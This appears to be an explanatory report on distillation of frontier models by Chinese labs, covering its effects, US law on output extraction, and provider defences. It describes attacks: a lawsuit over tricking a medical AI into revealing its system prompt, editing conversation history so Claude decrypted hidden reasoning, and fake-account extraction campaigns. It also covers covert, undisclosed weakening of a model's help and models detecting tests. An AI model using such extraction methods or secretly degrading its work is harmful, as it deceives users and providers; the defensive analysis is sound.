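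Those students learned from short answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used 800,000 samples from its own reasoning model, R1, for distillation, including about 600,000 worked solutions to reasoning problems. To compare distillation with reinforcement learning, it also trained two copies of the same base model, Qwen2.5 32B, one on R1's samples and the other by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps.

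| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Trained on R1's samples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled copy scored higher on every test and took much less computing to train. Epoch AI writes that this experiment used the teacher's full probabilities, but DeepSeek describes ordinary fine-tuning on written samples. Using written samples makes the result more relevant to closed models, because a competitor who managed to extract the traces could fine-tune on them in the same way.

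The same paper contains evidence that a large model needs a teacher much less than a small one does. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a 671-billion-weight base model using reinforcement learning, without showing it any worked solutions. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the distilled 32-billion-weight model and just short of R1's 79.8%. R1-Zero already had most of R1's mathematical ability, but it mixed languages and its output was hard to read, so DeepSeek added examples and further training to make R1.

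The benefit of distillation also depends on computing power. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that distilling from an existing teacher beats ordinary pretraining only up to a certain computing budget, which grows with the size of the student. If a developer must also train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary pretraining is better. A laboratory that uses somebody else's model doesn't have to train the teacher, but it can't apply this result directly, because the study used the teacher's full probabilities.

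A weaker model can be a better teacher. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teacher models each solve 5,000 maths problems, then trained five student models on each teacher's solutions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B averaged 88.3% on four maths tests, and Mistral's Magistral-Small averaged 71.0%. Yet one student, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 40.7% after learning from GPT-OSS and 47.6% after learning from Magistral. It scored highest, at 52.0%, after learning from an eight-billion-weight model in its own Qwen family, which was a better teacher for it than the 671-billion-weight R1.

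Yang and colleagues think a student learns most from steps it would rarely take itself but already ranks among the plausible ones. A measure based on this idea had an average correlation of 0.86 with the students' results. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests for something similar by giving a student the first part of a correct solution and checking whether it can finish it. If teachers from unfamiliar model families are often harder to learn from, Claude may be a worse teacher for a Chinese model than you would expect from its scores.

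The way a teacher reasons also affects how much a student gains. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), two teachers were almost equally accurate, at about 59%, but one had learned to reason more briefly. Training with that teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), distillation from a reasoning teacher raised the score of a student with under a billion weights by 18.7 points on a checklist for good summaries. A non-reasoning teacher of the same size as the reasoning one raised it by 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

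A good teacher can therefore help a small student a lot on a particular task, but choosing the right teacher is hard. The students in the 2026 experiments had at most 14 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A model that large might learn much more from Claude's answers, or its earlier training might already have covered most of what they contain.

### Estimates for Chinese laboratories

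Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. This gap can't confirm the claim by Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra that distillation may have taken six to nine months off the American lead, because the gap could have other causes. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the gap has stayed roughly constant because the difference in computing power has too.

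Epoch AI also guesses that distillation can reduce the computing needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A laboratory in the position of MiniMax or Zhipu would need a tenfold saving to catch up with Anthropic, which spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the two combined. One piece of evidence for several-fold savings is OLMo 3, which beat similar open models with a sixth of the training tokens, although distillation was only part of the reason. Another is that OpenAI makes cheaper "mini" models from its large ones. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the smaller model does considerably worse on some other tests.

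Converting computing savings into time allows a rough comparison with Chhabra's claim. If a Chinese laboratory's effective computing, meaning its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, grows fourfold a year, a twofold saving would be worth six months and a threefold saving about nine and a half. Chhabra's extra six to nine months would therefore require a twofold to threefold saving from distillation, which is within Epoch AI's range. But that range relies partly on models whose developers had full access to their own teacher model. Someone who gets answers through resold accounts will probably save less, so Chhabra's figure is possible but looks high.

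Lambert gives a lower estimate but doesn't quantify it. In Interconnects, he wrote that the amount of data he had estimated could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of training. For comparison, OLMo 3 used a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, and he thought a tenfold increase would be reasonable. Even so, he didn't consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' abilities, or expect anyone to be able to express its effect as a number of months.

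After Kimi K3 came out, Lambert argued that distillation was becoming less important. It helps a laboratory get started in a new field, such as the advanced physics problems on which American models are far ahead. The laboratory must still filter data, generate more and run extensive reinforcement learning, which now accounts for a larger share of final performance. Lambert adds that researchers who publish their data have struggled to get good results from the strongest teacher models, and that a smaller teacher often works better. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3.

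*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and argues that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese laboratories much. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, and R1-Zero started without a teacher's examples. A laboratory can also have its model attempt each problem several times and train it on the best attempt. The author says Western companies do their own kind of distillation by paying human experts to write out solutions, and that China has plenty of experts who could do the same. Chinese laboratories, like Zyphra, use models instead because people are slower and far more expensive.

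CNAS draws the opposite conclusion from the small size of China's market for expert-written data. It thinks Chinese laboratories may depend on American models because no domestic industry can supply the data instead. Both conclusions could be right over different periods. If American providers blocked all distillation tomorrow, Chinese laboratories might lose months while they hired experts and built new training tasks, but a few years later the loss might have little effect.

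The White House memorandum on distillation says that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026). Lebovic thinks this was true until recently but no longer always is, and cites the cyber skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for K3, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose those tests, but if K3 learned from Opus, something besides imitation must have helped it surpass Opus on them, such as reinforcement learning or material from other models. Distilled models do sometimes surpass the models they learned from. Lambert recalls a period when Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and credits much of this to distillation from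 Opus.

### Training the same model twice

The direct test is to train the same model with and without the teacher's data, which outside analysts can't do for a leading Chinese model, as CNAS explained. DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter model came close, but it compared distillation with reinforcement learning, and a laboratory today would use both. The missing comparison is between a model trained with distillation followed by reinforcement learning and one trained with the same reinforcement learning alone. If the second model caught up after a little more training, the teacher's data would have saved some computing, but if it never caught up, the data would have provided something the laboratory couldn't easily produce itself.

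A third copy should learn from the best substitute for Claude, such as answers from an open-weight model or human experts. A laboratory that lost access to Claude would use a substitute, so a comparison with a copy that had no teacher would exaggerate what the laboratory had gained from Claude in particular.

Base models that have never learned from another model are also hard to find, because the web text that everyone trains on now includes other models' reasoning traces. Microsoft says it trained a recent model to reason from scratch, but the Zyphra researcher doubts that Microsoft could have removed all such traces from the training text.

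Smaller experiments would be affordable. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities and whether existing open models already provide the same help. OLMo would be a good starting point because it is fully open. Researchers could remove the training data that came from closed models, replace it and retrain the model. The result might not hold for the largest models or the longest tasks. CNAS warns that a teacher model's grading may matter much more on a problem that takes 10 million tokens to solve than on one that takes 10,000. The Chinese laboratories are in the best position to find out, because they have the base models and the data, but they have little reason to publish a result that could be used to justify sanctions against them.

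## Whether learning from a model's outputs is theft in law

No US statute specifically covers distillation, so a provider suing a distiller would have to rely on copyright, trade secret, contract or computer-hacking law. Lee (2026), in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, writes that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller got access to the teacher model and what limits applied to that access. Variant's *License to Distill* similarly distinguishes between obtaining a model's answers and training on them, and finds that providers have much stronger claims over how the answers were obtained. Variant has an interest in the question because it is an investment firm that sees distillation as a check on the largest laboratories.

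### Copyright

To win a copyright case, a provider would have to show that it owns a protected work and that the distiller copied it. The distiller copies only the model's answers, and US copyright protects only works with a human author. The law firm Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* summarises a Copyright Office report that concluded prompts alone generally don't involve enough human contribution for copyright. The Office also rejected the argument that Congress must change the law because foreign companies distil American models.

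Even if copyright covered an answer, the provider probably wouldn't own it. Anthropic's terms give customers whatever rights exist in the outputs. As *Distilling the arguments down* points out, any copyright in the outputs used for training would therefore belong to the distillers.

A provider could try to claim copyright in the weights instead. But Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that copyright covers the weights either, because they are a functional product of automatic training. The provider would also have to argue that a model's answers derive from its weights as a film derives from a novel. Not everyone accepts that machine outputs lack an author. Variant cites a 2019 article by Jane Ginsburg and Luke Budiardjo, who argue that the person who trains a machine, or the person who requests an output, often contributes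 enough to be the output's author.

Courts have also been fairly tolerant of copying for reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to two cases about video games, *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*. Unlike distillers, the defendants had copied a rival's code, which they did to build compatible products. The courts permitted this because the defendants wanted the code's functions and not its creative expression.

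The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, but it helps only if the lock protects such a work. Variant also describes a case in which a competitor entered a database with somebody else's password. The court dismissed the claim because using a valid password without permission isn't the same as defeating the lock. In another case, a court thought Ticketmaster would probably win against a company whose bots got past the CAPTCHAs on Ticketmaster's site.

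### Trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because other people don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must also show that somebody acquired, used or disclosed it wrongfully. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, thinks the weights and training methods of a leading model easily qualify as secrets. But the distiller sees only the model's answers, which any customer could get. The Act treats reverse engineering as a proper way to learn a secret.

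The best precedent for providers is *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 appeals court decision. The defendants used a bot to take more than 43 million life insurance quotes from Compulife's public website in four days. The court accepted that no single quote was secret, since anyone could ask for one, but it held that using a bot to collect "an otherwise infeasible amount of data" could be improper, and that the defendants could have misappropriated the compilation.

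Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to mass distillation. Sokhansanj regards the case as the outer limit of trade secret law, and notes that it involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code. His reading is more persuasive because Compulife's secret was a stored collection of insurance rates, so enough quotes would reproduce a useful part of it. Sixteen million answers from Claude don't reproduce a part of Claude. Anthropic would have to persuade a court that the secret is what the model has learned as a whole, and that answers taken at scale can substitute for it. According to Variant, no court has accepted this.

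A provider would have a stronger claim over hidden reasoning traces than over the answers it sells, because it is at least trying to keep the traces secret. Sokhansanj accepts that access to full private reasoning would change the case, and Anthropic's report on Zhipu suggests that some distillers do capture reasoning.

How a distiller gets access also matters. The Act lists misrepresentation among the improper means of acquiring a secret, so using false accounts could count. Tishler considers it an open question whether an honest customer's breach of the terms could also count. The provider must then prove what the distiller did with the answers. A company might say that it used them only to check its own model, which Musk called standard practice, and the provider's logs could look much the same whether or not that was true.

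Someone who only downloads a distilled model faces a smaller but less predictable risk. The Act can apply to people who use a secret when they "knew or had reason to know" that somebody obtained it improperly. Tishler imagines a start-up that builds on an open model and later discovers that the model's developer distilled a closed one. She finds it unclear how the rule would apply to weights that anyone can download. Public accusations make the risk harder for users to judge. A business that adopted Kimi K3 after July 2026 had probably heard that the White House accused Moonshot of distillation, but it could not check whether the accusation was true.

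European law also permits a good deal of reverse engineering. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, people may observe, study, take apart or test a product that its maker has made available to the public. They may do the same with a product they lawfully possess, if no valid legal duty prevents them. The directive allows contracts to restrict this, so a provider in Europe could also rely on its terms of service. It is uncertain whether a model that stays on the provider's servers counts as a product under the directive.

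### The nearest lawsuits

Courts have not yet settled these questions. In May 2026, Tishler found no published decision directly addressing them, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have sued any of the laboratories they accuse. In the closest cases, OpenEvidence, an American company that makes an AI tool for doctors, sued three competitors in 2025 for allegedly extracting the tool's hidden instructions, known as a system prompt.

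The first defendant was the Canadian company Pathway Medical. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had impersonated a medical provider in Florida to get access, then sent dozens of messages designed to trick the tool into revealing how it worked. In one message quoted in the complaint, the user asked whether the antibiotic bacitracin belonged to a particular class of drugs, then asked for the "pr0mpt", spelt with a zero.

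OpenEvidence dropped that suit in October 2025 after Doximity, another company it was suing, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that it planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity. OpenEvidence then settled with the third company, Veracity Health. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* reports that Doximity has asked the judge to dismiss the remaining case, accusing OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition". In August 2026, Variant still described the case as a test of the trade secret theory.

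A ruling for OpenEvidence would be of limited help to providers, because a system prompt is a text that someone wrote and tried to hide, so it resembles an ordinary trade secret much more than a model's answers do. Another prominent case, xAI's suit against OpenAI, concerned employees and source code. A judge dismissed it in June 2026 without letting xAI amend its complaint again, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported.

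### Contract

Contract law gives providers their most obvious claim against the university group that distils a model under its own name. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Customers click to accept these terms, and courts routinely enforce such agreements. But Henderson and Lemley noted in 2025 that although model developers had suspended accounts, none had yet asked a court for damages or an injunction under such terms.

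One obstacle is preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that serve the same purpose. In 2024, a court applied this rule against X, formerly Twitter, which had sued the data company Bright Data for copying public posts. X's users owned the posts, and the court held that X could not use its standard terms to give itself something like a copyright in them. Anthropic could have the same problem, since it also gives users the rights in its models' outputs but wants to restrict how those outputs are used.

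The comparison is imperfect because X's posts were on a public website, while API customers pay for access under a contract. Variant cites law professor Guy Rub's review of four decades of decisions, which found that most contract claims survive preemption. The outcome would probably depend on the court.

A provider whose claim survived preemption would still need to show what it had lost. X also failed because the only loss it described in any detail came from the copying of posts, not from Bright Data's access to its website. A distiller that pays the normal price gives the provider revenue, so the provider's real loss comes from the competition that follows. If the provider sought damages for that loss, the court would again have to consider whether the provider may forbid the copying.

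The distiller could also argue that the clause breaks antitrust law. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn*, a judge let the case proceed on the allegation that LinkedIn gave potential competitors access to its API only if they promised not to compete. No court has decided whether such conditions are illegal. A distiller would have to show harm to competition in the market as a whole, which would be difficult while several companies sell similar models.

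A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and Henderson and Lemley stress that its restrictions don't bind others who obtain the outputs. If the university group publishes its dataset of Claude's answers, Anthropic may have a claim against the group, but a stranger who only downloads the dataset and trains a competing model on it hasn't breached a contract with Anthropic. The same rule protects some buyers. To sue SenseTime for breach of contract over the transcripts it allegedly bought, Anthropic would probably have to show that SenseTime had acted together with the sellers.

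Open-weight developers have a similar problem with their own licences. If copyright doesn't cover weights, Moonshot can enforce Kimi K3's commercial conditions only against people who agreed to them, and perhaps not even against those people.

### Fair use and the charge of hypocrisy

Closed providers defend their own training on other people's writing as fair use, an exception that allows some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Henderson and Lemley, like Tan and Masnick, object that these companies now want to stop others from training on their models' outputs.

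When authors sued Anthropic for training on their books, the court accepted that the training was fair use. Anthropic settled the remaining claims, that it had downloaded pirated copies, for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, according to Fortune (2026). The court had treated the training separately from how Anthropic got the books. Anthropic can therefore consistently say that people may learn from material they obtained honestly, but not from material they obtained by fraud. On that principle, the rival laboratory with thousands of false accounts is in the wrong but the university group is not, although Anthropic's terms may forbid what the group did.

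Anthropic can answer that the group agreed to its terms and should keep to them. Fair use is a defence against copyright claims and doesn't excuse a breach of contract. But when Reddit sued Anthropic for collecting posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement, Anthropic argued that the contract claim was really a copyright claim, which would have let it rely on fair use. According to Variant, a federal court rejected this in March 2026 and sent the case back to a state court, where Anthropic again argued that copyright law preempts the contract claim. If Anthropic wins on that point, distillers can use the decision against Anthropic's own terms, and if it loses, those terms will be easier to enforce.

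Copyright would create a sharper conflict if a provider used it against a distiller. In September 2026, an appeals court rejected the fair use defence of ROSS, a start-up that had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect others to test how far its reasoning goes. A provider could cite the decision against a distiller, because a distilled model competes with its teacher more directly than a chatbot competes with a novel. Authors and publishers could then use the same argument against the provider.

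### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it unlawful to access a computer without authorisation, or to go beyond the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer hadn't broken this law by searching a licence-plate database for money, because he had permission to use the database and his improper purpose didn't make the search unauthorised. By the same reasoning, the university group doesn't commit computer fraud by training a model on answers it was allowed to request, even if the provider forbids that use.

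Using someone else's credentials, however, can violate the CFAA. Sokhansanj points to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the CFAA convictions of defendants who had entered other people's details to get past a public website's identity check and extract protected records. A distiller that logs in with a hospital's stolen password would be in a similar position.

The law is less clear about a distiller that paid for an account opened under an invented name. It deceived the provider but got only the access that any customer can get. The provider's claim of unauthorised access is much stronger after a ban. Variant reports that courts have accepted the theory that people who return through fake accounts after a service has revoked their access are using it without authorisation. Anthropic's description of resellers that replaced each closed account seems to fit this theory.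 But if Anthropic closed a reseller's accounts without knowing which laboratory was behind them, the laboratory could argue that it was never banned. Anthropic would have a stronger claim if it identified the laboratory and told it directly not to use the service.

A company that sues under the CFAA must also show at least $5,000 in losses. Some courts count the cost of investigating an intrusion and strengthening the system, and a large provider's costs would easily exceed that amount. Others require harm to the computers themselves, which a distiller's requests normally don't cause.

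### Punishing deception or owning the outputs

Sokhansanj concludes that the law should punish deceptive access but not create a property right in outputs. Providers could share evidence about false accounts with each other and the government, which could then help them build cases under the CFAA. He opposes defining distillation itself as trade secret theft, even if the definition applied only to sanctions or criminal cases, because companies might later use it in their own lawsuits. He also points out that the leading laboratories learned from published research, open-source software and their users' data. If they could stop others from learning in turn, a few companies would gain even more control over AI.

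In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado argues that existing law is probably not enough against coordinated extraction by groups with ties to a foreign state. Variant explains that an American provider might win in court against a Chinese laboratory but could rarely enforce the judgment. Enforcement would be easier against a company with substantial business abroad, such as Alibaba, than against a start-up that operates mainly in China. Maldonado therefore supports new sanctions through H.R. 8283, but wants Congress to base them on account fraud combined with systematic extraction rather than breaches of a company's terms.

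Sokhansanj also wants the law to target fraud, and disagrees mainly about whether the existing penalties are strong enough. He accepts that sanctions may be useful, though he expects them to work better as punishment than as a way to stop distillation.

The difficulty of enforcing judgments against Chinese laboratories is a reasonable argument for sanctions but a poor one for a property right in outputs, because a laboratory that can ignore a judgment for computer fraud can just as easily ignore one for copying outputs. The new right would be much more effective against people in the United States, including those who had never used the closed model. For example, if the Chinese models that helped train Thinking Machines' Inkling were trained on Claude's outputs, a broad enough right could give Anthropic a claim against Thinking Machines, and perhaps against businesses that use Inkling. Variant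 expects American providers to turn to competitors like these next, and thinks current law gives those providers few grounds to sue.

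## What providers can do themselves, and what it costs legitimate users

A provider can hinder an extraction campaign without winning a lawsuit. Because it runs the model on its own servers, it can decide who gets an account, how much each customer may request, and how much of the model's reasoning to return with the answer. These controls don't affect people who run open-weight models on their own machines, but they do affect the provider's paying customers, almost none of whom are extracting anything.

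### Identity checks and limits on use

In February 2026, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. The extra checks therefore affect students, academics and new companies, who often have the least paperwork to show.

Sign-up checks stop a careless distiller more easily than an organised one, which can buy access from a reseller. CNAS describes a mature resale trade that also serves Chinese developers and researchers who only want help with coding or translation. One reseller lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses, so closing its accounts makes its service more expensive but may not end it.

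One bad customer can get a legitimate reseller banned. On 20 October, according to the *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic began letting resellers label each request with the customer it came from, so that it could ban one customer without banning the others. In return, the reseller tells Anthropic more about who its customers are and what each one does.

A per-account usage limit low enough to stop an extraction campaign would block the online shop first, because campaigns spread their requests over many accounts. Anthropic's letter about Alibaba described 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in 45 days. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day if every account ran throughout. Accounts that Anthropic closed early must have been busier, but the shop sends thousands of emails a day through a single account.

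### Finding 1,000 extractors among a million accounts

Providers therefore try to detect extraction and act only against the accounts responsible. They can look at what the prompts ask for, who opened the account, where the traffic comes from and how the account behaves over time. Even a very accurate detector can flag more legitimate accounts than extracting ones, because so few customers are extracting anything.

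Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts are being used to extract its model. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts would flag 950 extractors and 9,990 legitimate customers. Only about 9% of the flags would be correct, so closing every flagged account would cut off more than ten legitimate customers for each extractor.

| Share of innocent accounts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
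|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90% |

Catching the last 5% of extractors would hardly change these shares. Nearly all the improvement comes from making fewer mistakes about innocent accounts.

The middle row is close to what Anthropic reports for one of its detectors. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许's Chinese summary of the company's October announcement, says the system that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning misjudges less than 0.1% of harmless traffic. If that figure counts requests, it doesn't translate directly into wrongly flagged accounts, and a customer who sends 10,000 harmless requests a day could have up to ten blocked.

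A weak detector is still useful if a flag leads to a closer look rather than a ban. It reduces the search from a million accounts to about 11,000. If a second check had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, it would flag about 902 extractors and 100 innocent customers, so 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. Innocent customers flagged by the first check would lose some privacy and perhaps some time, but most would keep their accounts.

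### Evidence from many accounts

The second check often involves looking at several accounts together. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any business might send that prompt, but when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, they look like an attempt to collect training data.

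A provider can be much surer about a group of linked accounts than about any one account in it. Suppose 20 accounts share a payment card, and the detector wrongly flags each innocent account 1% of the time. If all 20 are innocent and the mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags five or more is about one in 730,000. If all 20 belong to a distiller, the detector will almost certainly flag at least five.

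Pooling evidence across accounts assumes that the detector's errors on each account are independent, but they may not be. Twenty students on the same course might pay with the same university card and send near-identical prompts for an assignment. If the detector mistakes one of them for a distiller, it will probably mistake the others too. Pooling works best when it combines different kinds of evidence, such as similar prompts and shared infrastructure among accounts that claim to be unrelated.

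Privacy terms limit how much data a provider can pool. Many businesses use Claude or GPT through a cloud company, and CNAS quotes Amazon's promise that "users' inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers". The hospital from earlier might choose Amazon for that reason. But Anthropic may be unable to see that a campaign on its API is continuing on Amazon's servers. Amazon can see its part of the traffic, but its promises may restrict how it uses the data internally, and its security and sales teams may each have only some of the evidence. CNAS adds that the contracts can leave it unclear whether the developer or the cloud company is responsible for stopping a campaign.

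Some customers also arrange for the provider to keep none of their data, which makes patterns that build up over weeks hard to find. Anthropic requires special permission for this arrangement on its strongest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and otherwise keeps data from them for 30 days. A hospital that can't accept this has to use a weaker model or run an open one.

### Hidden reasoning

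Reasoning traces make better training material than bare answers, so providers hide or summarise them. Anthropic's 2025 documentation, *Extended thinking*, explains that a different model wrote the summaries, and that customers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models had to contact the sales team. Some newer models return no readable reasoning by default, though customers pay the same for the reasoning whether or not they can read it.

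Anthropic has tested how well summarising a model's reasoning protects against distillation. According to 许, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The student trained on summaries did substantially worse but was still good at programming, so summarising seems to reduce what a distiller gains without removing it.

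When a provider shows only a summary of a model's reasoning trace, researchers lose evidence of how the model reached its answer. If a model gives a wrong medical answer, the full trace might show whether it misread the question, lacked a fact or made a mistake partway through. A trace may also show that a model has detected that it is being tested, or is planning something its user didn't ask for. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that reading traces is a valuable but fragile way to catch misbehaviour. If a step is missing from a summary written by another model, a researcher can't tell whether the original reasoning skipped it or the summary left it out.

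Open-weight models are a partial substitute, because anyone who runs one can read every token it writes. But a finding about DeepSeek's R1 may not hold for Claude, and the most capable models are usually closed. A provider can give trusted researchers full access, though the researchers would then depend on the company whose model they are examining.

### Answers that teach badly

A provider could instead leave the reasoning visible and make it poor training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how the teacher chooses each token. The chance of choosing token x becomes proportional to:

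exp( log p(x)/τ + λ · Δ(x) )

Here p(x) is the teacher's ordinary probability for the token and τ is the temperature. Δ(x) estimates how much training on that token would harm a student, and λ sets the weight given to that harm. When λ is zero, the teacher writes normally. If "so" and "thus" are equally probable, and λ · Δ is 1 for "thus" and 0 for "so", the teacher will write "thus" 73% of the time.

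The provider doesn't have access to the distiller's student model, so it estimates the harm with a small model of its own. It works out which change to that model's weights would make it worse at, say, mathematics, and applies a little of that change to a copy. If the damaged copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would push a student toward being worse at mathematics too.

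On mathematics problems, students trained on the altered traces did much worse than students trained on ordinary traces from an equally accurate teacher. But the teacher also became less accurate as λ rose, so paying customers would get less accurate answers too. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) later retrained only the teacher's final layer for the same purpose, and reported that students did very badly while the teacher performed as well as before or better.

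These experiments used models far smaller than Claude or Kimi K3, and it is uncertain how much the spoiled traces would harm a student model very different from the one the provider tested on. A distiller can also clean up what it collects, as Zhipu did with captured reasoning. A provider that already hides its traces gains little from spoiling them, except some protection if they leak. The effect on honest users is harder to justify than with a summary, because they would be reading, possibly without knowing it, reasoning that the provider had deliberately made less instructive.

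### Watermarks and fingerprints

Watermarks may reveal copying after it happens, but they don't prevent it. A provider can use a secret rule to make its model slightly favour certain tokens. The text reads normally, but anyone who knows the rule can count the favoured tokens and see that they appear more often than chance would predict. A model trained on enough of this text also favours those tokens.

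*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that traces of a watermark can be detected in a student model with high confidence even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked. Detection was easiest when the researchers had the student's weights and could examine its probabilities directly. An accusation of extraction is therefore easier to check against an open-weight model than a closed one.

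A positive watermark test would show that a teacher model's text had reached the student model, but not how. The student's developer might have used false accounts to query Claude, collected web pages where other people had posted Claude's answers, or distilled an open model that had been trained on those answers. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Chinese models contained American "watermarks", but proving misconduct by any one laboratory would require both a published test and evidence of how that laboratory obtained the text.

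Anthropic now watermarks text from several Claude models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, but presents this as a way to mark AI-generated content, not as a defence against distillation. The watermark can be missing from Sonnet 4.6's text when a customer changes the settings that control how the model picks tokens.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's abilities and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a paragraph from the card in which Anthropic disclosed that the model would give less effective help with developing frontier language models. The examples included building pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chips.

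Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would limit its help without telling the user, by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations or using a slightly retrained version. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its safeguards against distillation attempts were separate and visible, so the hidden limits were aimed at people using Claude to build a rival model, whether or not they trained that model on Claude's answers.

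Anthropic's reason for the limits, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, was that it might otherwise speed up developers whose models would pose similar risks without comparable safeguards. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Lambert calling the company "anti-science" and Dean Ball calling the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else.

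Anthropic backed down almost immediately, telling WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces this statement and a longer explanation to developers. Flagged requests would now go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would see this every time. API customers would get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic also revised the system card to describe the new behaviour.

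Anthropic explained to developers why it had hidden the limits. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way round it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Anthropic warned that making the limits visible might lead to more false positives while it refined the system.

It was still the better choice. A user who sees a refusal can rephrase the request, complain or switch to another model, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it, and a researcher testing the model may publish wrong results. Even a very low error rate doesn't help the users who are affected if they can't find out. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the system card, makes the same distinction, arguing that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but made a serious mistake in concealing it. Willison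 would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

### Anthropic's October measures

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The main defence, "preserved thinking", fixes a weakness in how Claude's hidden reasoning is transmitted.

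When a customer's program holds a long conversation with Claude through the API, it receives Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks that it can't read, and sends them back with each new message so that Claude can continue where it left off. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that someone who edited the earlier conversation could get Claude to decrypt a block and print the contents. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails unless the customer chooses to have the block removed and let Claude answer without it.

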